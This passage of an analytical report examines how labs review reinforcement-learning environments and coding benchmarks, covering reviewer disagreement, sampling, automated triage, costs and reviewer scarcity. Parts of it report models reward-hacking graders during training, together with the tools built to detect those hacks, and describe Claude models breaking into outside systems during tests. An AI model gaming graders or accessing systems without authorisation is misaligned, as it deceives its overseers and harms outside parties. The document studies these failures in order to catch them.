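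The ratings from OpenAI's hired developers were no more consistent. Oliva and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.41 for the developers' ratings of the tests. For their ratings of the descriptions, the paper gives 0.21 in one part and 0.24 in another.

The raw counts make the disagreement easier to see. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses OpenAI's labels but keeps only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. Before further cleaning, that left 1,110 of the 1,699 tasks for clarity and 981 for tests. These numbers can be combined with the share of tasks that at least one reviewer rejected:

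| Complaint | At least one of three reviewers | All three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The description is too vague | About 650 tasks (38%) | About 60 tasks (4%) |
| The tests may reject valid work | About 1,040 tasks (61%) | About 320 tasks (19%) |

The same labels can therefore show unfair tests in 19 percent of the tasks or in 61 percent, depending on how many reviewers have to object. OpenAI chose the strictest rule because it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. A lab that has paid for every task might choose a looser rule.

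Reviewers can also be wrong when they agree. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reread the tasks on which OpenAI's reviewers had been unanimous. They removed 148 of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had approved, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found flaws in at least 82 of 138 tasks, even though three reviewers had already checked each one and reported no serious fault.

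Organisations have also reached different estimates of the share of invalid tasks in the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 to 10 percent and noted that a looser criterion would bring the figure closer to 5. OpenAI's later audit implies at least 16 percent.

Reviewers disagree about tasks as well as bug reports. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a review of 89 command-line tasks in which the developers had moved some details from the instructions to elsewhere in the environment. Four reviewers answered five questions about each task. All four passed only 29 tasks, a single reviewer objected to another 25, and all four objected to three. The first author revised every task that drew an objection and returned it to the people who had objected, until everyone was satisfied. A single randomly chosen reviewer per task would have missed many of these objections.

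Reviewers can agree much more often when the question is narrower. In *UniCode*, the five experts agreed 92.3 percent of the time. Contest problems are self-contained, so a reviewer doesn't need to know a project's conventions. But 98.2 percent of the problems were valid, and reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree, so the 92.3 percent figure can't be compared with an alpha. In *SWE-Cycle*, a researcher who rechecked 48 verdicts without seeing the earlier labels found only one discrepancy. The annotators had the reference solution, the submitted patch and the logs, which made it easier to judge whether an attempt worked.

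Reviewers seem to agree more when they know the project. Oliva and colleagues agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a Python library they had already discussed at length. They agreed least in a week that involved SQLGlot, a database query library they didn't know well. They concluded that large-scale review needs people who actively contribute to each project. Hiring a moderator to settle disagreements, as they say OpenAI did, would have added about 25 percent to their hours.

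### What a random sample can show

A lab that can't review every task can review a random sample. If a share r of all tasks is flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in a sample of n tasks is about (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no flaws in the sample, the lab can be 95 percent confident that the flaw rate is below about 3/n, or 1 percent for a sample of 300.

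At about an hour per task, reviewing the sample of 300 tasks takes 300 hours. The assurance from a clean sample depends on reviewers recognising every flaw they see. If they recognise only half, the same sample shows only that the flaw rate is below 2 percent. A $400,000 contract may buy as few as 200 tasks, which is fewer than the sample.

A small sample can expose a bad batch. If 10 percent of the tasks are flawed, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. A buyer could use such a sample to decide whether to reject a delivery or inspect it more closely.

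But sampling doesn't remove flaws from the tasks nobody reviewed. If 1,000 tasks in a collection of 10,000 are flawed, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 of them, and about 970 will remain after reviewers repair those. Even a collection of this size that passes the 1 percent test could contain nearly 100 flawed tasks, and one of those might have an exploit that a model can use elsewhere.

Reviewing a sample can also help fix the tasks outside it if the flaws have recurring causes. After the fresh experts had tried 96 tasks, *APEX-Agents* applied the resulting fixes to the rest of the benchmark. This works for a badly worded rubric template or a shared grading program, because someone can search for other tasks that use it, but not for a mistake that one author made once.

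### What triage saves and what it misses

Most projects now put automated checks first. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark of command-line tasks, describes four layers of review in order of cost. Automated checks run every time an author changes a task, and people review only the tasks that pass. To help the human reviewers, one AI agent assesses each task and another compares it with existing tasks. The developers use the reviewers' corrections to refine the agents' rubrics.

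How much human review triage saves depends on its accuracy. Suppose a lab has 1,000 tasks, 300 of them flawed, and its triage has the same recall (71.4 percent) and precision (57.1 percent) as the Terminal-Bench workflow that Buchanan and colleagues evaluated.

- The triage flags 214 of the 300 flawed tasks (71.4 percent).
- It also flags 161 sound tasks, since only 57.1 percent of its flags are right. People therefore review 375 tasks.
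- The other 86 flawed tasks pass without anyone looking at them.
- If the reviewers make no mistakes and discard all 214 flawed tasks they see, the lab keeps 786 tasks, and 86 of those (11 percent) are flawed.

At 2 hours per flagged task, the review takes 750 hours. Having two people rate all 1,000 tasks at the SWE-Gym rate would take 1,050 hours. Triage therefore saves less than a third of the labour, mainly because it flags more than a third of the tasks.

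Reviewers make mistakes. If they recognise 80 percent of the flawed tasks they see and wrongly discard 10 percent of the sound ones, about 129 of the 813 remaining tasks, or 16 percent, are flawed. Better reviewers can't bring the figure below 11 percent, because they never see 86 of the flawed tasks.

When a collection has fewer flawed tasks, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks are flawed and the triage flags sound tasks at the same rate as before, people review about 254 tasks, of which 36 are flawed, so six out of seven flags are false alarms. About 14 flawed tasks still get through, or 1.5 percent of those the lab keeps. Reviewers who reject flag after flag may also become less attentive, though none of these studies measured that.

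Newer tools for particular flaws seem more accurate. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate how far a task's tests go beyond its instruction, and flagged a task only when both rated the tests as overly strict. On 206 benchmark tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 tasks had overly strict tests, people would review about 295 tasks, and 33 flawed ones would go unflagged.

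These results probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the known answers come mostly from clear cases. Many of the faulty examples were tasks whose tests all three of OpenAI's reviewers had rejected, and the models caught 97 percent of those in the final test. They caught 78 percent of the faulty tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer instructions. When Aggarwal and Hu ran the models on all of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the two ratings differed by at least two points on the four-point scale for about one task in ten. The models also did not check for tests that accept wrong work.

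### Judgements that still need a person

When a wrong patch passes, the grader has made a false accept. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a failing patch doesn't prove a false reject in the same way, because the patch may be wrong. To identify a false reject, someone has to decide whether the patch satisfies an instruction written in ordinary language.

In one example, a Django date-entry form crashed when a user submitted an enormous year. The person who reported the bug asked only that the form stop crashing, but the hidden test required it to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the user's original input, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would fail. Running code can't settle whether a competent developer should have guessed "0-0-0".

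Tests can still provide indirect evidence. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements in the tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 percent passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29 percent of the failed patches passed. So most of the flags probably identified a real problem, but some loosened tests may have accepted wrong patches.

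People also have to set the standard that models apply. Another Django task was to mark an old template feature, length_is, as outdated, and its test checked the exact wording of the warning, which the human reviewers considered unfair. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two coding agents explored the repository, found that other Django tests also check exact warnings, and concluded that the wording was part of the intended behaviour. Both views are reasonable, because the reviewers were applying a rule that tests should accept any valid solution and the agents were going by the project's usual practice.

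Once people have made such decisions, models can reuse them. The same paper presents ExLabel, a tool that compares a model's verdicts with past human labels, stores the lessons and retrieves relevant ones for each new task. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged tests in Python tasks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.4 with the stored lessons and 12.7 without them. Even with the lessons, it wrongly rejected 21 percent of the sound tests.

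That loss may be acceptable for training data. The researchers used ExLabel to filter 5,000 tasks from the SWE-rebench training collection, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on successful attempts at the remaining tasks. The model solved 66.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered data, even though it had fewer than half as many training examples. However, the experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and SWE-bench Verified has unfair tests of its own.

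People who can make these judgements are harder to find in specialist fields. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, aims to have an expert in a closely related field review every task. It recruits reviewers from researchers whose own tasks have passed a first check, meets each one individually, and audits their first review. Among other things, reviewers check that the instruction doesn't explain what a competent researcher should already know. A general software engineer couldn't judge this, just as Rajan couldn't decide how much error to allow in a map of magnetic susceptibility.

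Less specialised people or agents can do part of the work. For *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark about natural hazards, doctoral-level reviewers chose the scientific question, the admissible evidence and the necessary calculations. Undergraduates checked sources and calculations, and agents replayed each task before a person inspected it. Even with this division of labour, reviewers spent an average of more than 50 hours each.

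Choosing a repair also requires someone to decide what the task is for. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench fixed the cause of a fault, while others only loosened a pattern until the failing attempt passed. In a task called query-optimize, the grader required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction omitted this requirement. The maintainers could have dropped the requirement, but they added it to the instruction instead, which kept the restriction and made the task fair.

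## Does human review limit how fast environments can be produced?

Human review limits production only if people have to look at a large share of the tasks. For most coding tasks they probably don't, because AI models now do much of the checking and a lab can discard any task that looks doubtful. Some flawed tasks still get through. Review is more likely to slow production in specialist fields, where a task can take many hours to check and few people are qualified to do it.

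### The case that quality control is the bottleneck

In Barber and Denain's interviews, one founder of an environment company called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Another founder said that their company's revenue depended on how fast it could make tasks of the required quality. A researcher at a newer AI lab found it hard to recruit people to oversee the work.

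Companies that sell carefully checked tasks benefit if buyers think careful checking is scarce, though the researcher doesn't have this incentive. The complaint is also about supervising the contractors who write the tasks, and hiring more reviewers gives managers more people to supervise.

Buyers reject bad work. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade report, labs now calculate the return on the data they buy, test whether it improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. Auriel W describes throwing away vendors' environments that had ruined a training run, and advises developers to fix any environment that fails in more than 5 percent of attempts before blaming the model. But labs don't publish how much of what they buy they reject, so it's hard to tell how much poor quality reduces production.

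### Review costs and computing costs

The main argument against a bottleneck is that review is cheap compared with running the tasks. If review costs $100 an hour, the SWE-Bench Pro repair average of 0.55 hours per task would cost $55. That is about 2 percent of the $2,400 that Mechanize expected a lab to spend on running a task. Two hours of review per task would cost $200, or about 8 percent.

Automated audits cost far less. Rajan's comparisons of passing patches with reference solutions cost about 60 cents to $5 per hundred trajectories. Wang and colleagues' detector, which looks for the point in a rubric-based training run where hacking begins, cost about 5 cents per run.

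However, some developers spend much less than $2,400 per task. Reflection trained its Beam model on nearly one million tasks, using 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, which would cost $28 million at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, or roughly $28 per task. Reviewing every task at $55 would have cost about twice as much as the training. Many of these tasks were short mathematics and science questions, which should also be quicker to review, and the $28 leaves out earlier experiments. Still, human review is cheap relative to computing only for a lab that spends heavily on each task.

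Human review can also be expensive in specialist fields. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, and at that rate two hours of review costs $800. The reviewers of *EarthVerse*, a natural hazards benchmark, spent more than 50 hours per task, which would cost over $5,000 even at $100 an hour.

### A simple model of output

A lab with enough money can still run out of reviewers' time. Let B be the number of tasks that builders can make in a week and H the number of hours that reviewers can work. If people review a share f of the tasks and spend h hours on each, then:

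weekly output = the smaller of B and H ÷ (f × h)

A hundred reviewers working 40 hours a week supply 4,000 hours. If each review takes 2 hours, the most they can clear is:

| Share of tasks that people review (f) | Weekly limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 tasks |
| 37.5% | About 5,300 tasks |
| 5% | 40,000 tasks |

The middle row uses the share that triage flagged in the earlier example based on Terminal-Bench. If builders make 3,000 tasks a week, review limits output when people check every task, but not when they check 37.5 percent of them.

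These limits apply to every task that leaves the process, including flawed ones. In the Terminal-Bench example, 30 percent of the tasks were flawed and triage missed 86 of every 300 flawed tasks. If perfect reviewers checked all 2,000 tasks, the lab would get 1,400 sound tasks and no flawed ones. With triage and the same reviewers, the lab would get about 3,700 sound tasks and 460 flawed ones.

The problem is worse if people review only 5 percent of tasks. Even if triage sent them only flawed tasks, they would see 50 of the 300 flawed tasks in every 1,000, leaving 250 among the 950 they didn't review. So a lab can review this few tasks only if few are flawed to begin with, or if software repairs or discards most of the flawed ones without human review.

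### Letting software discard tasks

Reflection started with several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own pipelines, and discarded most of them for poor quality or unsuitable difficulty.

Language models first checked the instruction, reference solution and tests for each of its coding tasks. In a stricter review, models then checked whether the instruction supported every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced what the instruction required, and whether a trivial solution could pass. Three separate model calls assessed each question, and one unfavorable answer was enough to reject the task. Other agents then wrote alternative solutions that the tests might wrongly reject and incomplete ones that the tests might wrongly accept.

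Such strict rules discard good tasks. If each of the nine calls independently rejected 5 percent of sound tasks, together they would reject 37 percent. A lab can afford that loss when its own pipeline makes tasks cheaply, but not when it pays $2,000 for each one. Reflection describes vendors' tasks as good and difficult but expensive, and found that it needed its own pipelines to reach the scale it wanted.

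Experts still tested the automated checks for the command-line tasks, looking for cases where a model's verdict didn't match what the check was meant to measure. This kind of work grows with the number of checks, not the number of tasks. Reflection also allowed for flaws in the filtered tasks. On coding tasks, another model looked for hacking in submissions that passed during training, and any it flagged got no reward.

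*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an agent that builds training tasks without supervision. Every task has to pass tests of its grader, an audit for reward hacking and a review by a second model. But agents working in parallel kept producing the same few kinds of task. In materials science, most tasks came to focus on two physical properties until the developers gave each agent its own subfield. A lab that no longer needs many reviewers may therefore run short of varied ideas.

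Benchmark makers need fewer tasks, so they can review each one more carefully. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, an agent reviews each draft task and suggests changes to its author. Two people then independently review every draft the agent accepts.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

Software can also settle the clear cases and leave the disputed ones to people. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection. If either model flagged a test as possibly too strict, both models wrote a patch that followed the instruction but differed from the reference solution on the suspicious detail. A task counted as faulty if either patch failed its tests and the model that wrote that patch judged it a reasonable reading of the instruction.

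The audit found 1,091 faulty tasks, or 48 percent. Both models confirmed 963 of them and disagreed about the other 128. If people reviewed only those 128 tasks, f would be 5.7 percent, and the work would take 256 hours at 2 hours per task. Rating 840 SWE-Gym tasks by hand took researchers 882 hours. But the models could be wrong when they agree, and these verdicts cover only false rejects. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed the final checks.

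Zeng and colleagues' repair loop gives a rough idea of how much work remains for false accepts. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 of their tasks without hints. Afterwards, three new exploit attempts failed on 201 of those tasks (68 percent), leaving 94 that a lab could discard or give to a person.

A lab can also choose which attempts to examine during training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests this with small models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their attempts. A stronger grader checked some of the attempts that had passed the ordinary grader. When it started with tasks that the model rarely passed, half as many checks were enough to remove the hacking.

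Choosing rarely passed tasks worked only with a suitable penalty for hacks. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and all the passes in a group of attempts are hacks. If the stronger grader changes their rewards to 0, every attempt has the same score and the group doesn't change the model. If it changes them to −1, training pushes the model away from the hack. When hacks were scored 0, choosing rarely passed tasks was no better than choosing at random. The same rule might help a lab decide which attempts to have people review, but the experiments didn't test that.

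Fixing many tasks at once also saves reviewers' time. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, Dan and colleagues stopped the grader from running irrelevant tests on 253 Go-language tasks. Of the 391 tasks they repaired, 223 needed task-specific changes only to their grading files, and many of those changes were similar. In *K2-Horizon*, too, the largest class of exploits was in the systems where the tasks ran, not in the tasks themselves. But 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests with unstated requirements, and somebody had to work out what was missing from each instruction.

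Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a lab can use AI to review millions of transcripts. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 153,000 hours at one minute each.

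The search covered unauthorised access, which probably leaves clearer traces than a weak test does. Reviewers, whether human or AI, can't catch a problem in a record that the search leaves out. An earlier, smaller search had missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic found the group only while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator.

### Longer tasks and repeated checks

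AI tools can shorten each review as well as reduce the number of reviews. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* reports that its review agents have cut reviewing time, but doesn't say by how much. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro, tested its changes with trial runs by models instead of having engineers solve the tasks.

Tasks are getting longer. Huxiu reports that some office tasks have rubrics with 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each criterion, a rubric with 100 criteria takes over three hours to review, not including the time needed to try the task and test the environment.

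Finished tasks may also need to be reviewed again. Dan and colleagues point out that better agents reach faults that earlier agents did not reach. If a lab had 100,000 finished tasks and 1 percent of them needed another 2-hour review each week, these reviews would take 2,000 hours a week. That is half of the team's time, so the team could review only half as many new tasks. With 200,000 finished tasks, it would have no time for new ones.

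The 1 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often training tasks need a second review. A lab can also avoid second reviews by discarding the tasks that need them. When Reflection saw a new hack during training, it removed the affected tasks, and its collection shrank over time. But a lab that does this has to keep making replacements, and it may lose the hard tasks it most needs.

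### Finding qualified reviewers

Reviewing a million tasks at 0.55 hours each would take 550,000 hours, or about 275 people working full-time for a year. The large data contractors could probably find that many programmers, but finding enough specialists would be harder, and higher pay wouldn't quickly create more of them. If only 20 people understand a field well enough and each can spare 5 hours a week, they have 100 hours between them, enough for two tasks a week at 50 hours per task.

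People in the industry disagree about how scarce experts are. By early 2026, the founder had told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard." In November, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that building a network of experts had become difficult. Mahapatra said a good Python programmer was no longer enough, because models also needed to see how that person gets different tools working together inside a customer management system. Mercor makes money by finding experts, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. It also estimates that leading labs have only 2 to 5 percent of the data they need.

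Mercor's growth suggests that companies can still buy a lot more expert work. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says Mercor's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Most of that money goes to contractors, but some of the growth may reflect higher pay rather than more work. Also, someone who can write a task isn't necessarily good at finding faults in one.

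In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, He Yunzhong, who is responsible for post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, said that suppliers can expand or redirect a freelance workforce more easily than full-time staff they train themselves, but that freelancers are less capable and their quality is harder to guarantee. A supplier that expands quickly by hiring freelancers therefore needs more quality control just as its experienced staff are busiest.

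Labs also use their own researchers for data work. An unnamed source told Huxiu that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data, and the article says that teams at Chinese labs may help label data while they wait for computing time. If this is accurate, producing good data takes time that those people could otherwise spend on research.

### How long review takes

Hiring more reviewers doesn't always make a particular environment ready sooner, because attacks on a grader and repairs to it have to alternate. If an environment needs ten rounds of two days each, it takes 20 days however many people work on it.

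The delay from human review doesn't have to reduce weekly output, because a company can work on hundreds of environments at once and finish some every day. The delay matters more when a lab wants to train on a new kind of work, since the first environments for that work have to go through every round of review before training can start.

Auditing during training avoids some of the wait. Wang and colleagues ran their detector alongside training, so it didn't hold up the next step. The regular audits during the *Avalon-M1* run kept close inspection manageable by limiting it to the three best attempts from every environment, or 441 per round. The developers confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. But an audit during training may find a flaw only after the model has learned from it.

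### Does review slow AI research?

Barber and Denain argue that creating good environments has become a key bottleneck for improving AI, because a lab without them risks wasting much of the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning. They also cite the researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for further progress. These arguments concern the supply of environments in general, and review is only one part of producing them.

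Ross Taylor, who helped lead Meta's Galactica model, made a narrower argument in mid-2025 in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*. He said a lack of good evaluations for tasks such as automating research held back anyone building agents or superintelligence. He also expected physical experiments and scientific instruments to limit progress in many sciences, which better graders wouldn't change. The host, Nathan Lambert, thought a shortage of computing power would prevent a rapid takeoff.

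Beam's training suggests that a lab may not need carefully reviewed environments for every skill. During one part of the run, before the model had trained on any search or browsing tasks, its score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Reflection also reports that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and showed no sign of levelling off. But this was one model, and a gain on web research doesn't show that training on other tasks would teach a model to do AI research.

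Environments for AI research are harder to review because the tasks can be long and the people best qualified to check them are often the lab's own researchers. If a lab wanted 1,000 such tasks and each took 10 hours to review, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. A large lab could staff that, but it would take those researchers away from other work, and stronger models might later expose flaws they had missed. On these assumptions, review would somewhat delay the lab's work on automating AI research but is unlikely to stop it.
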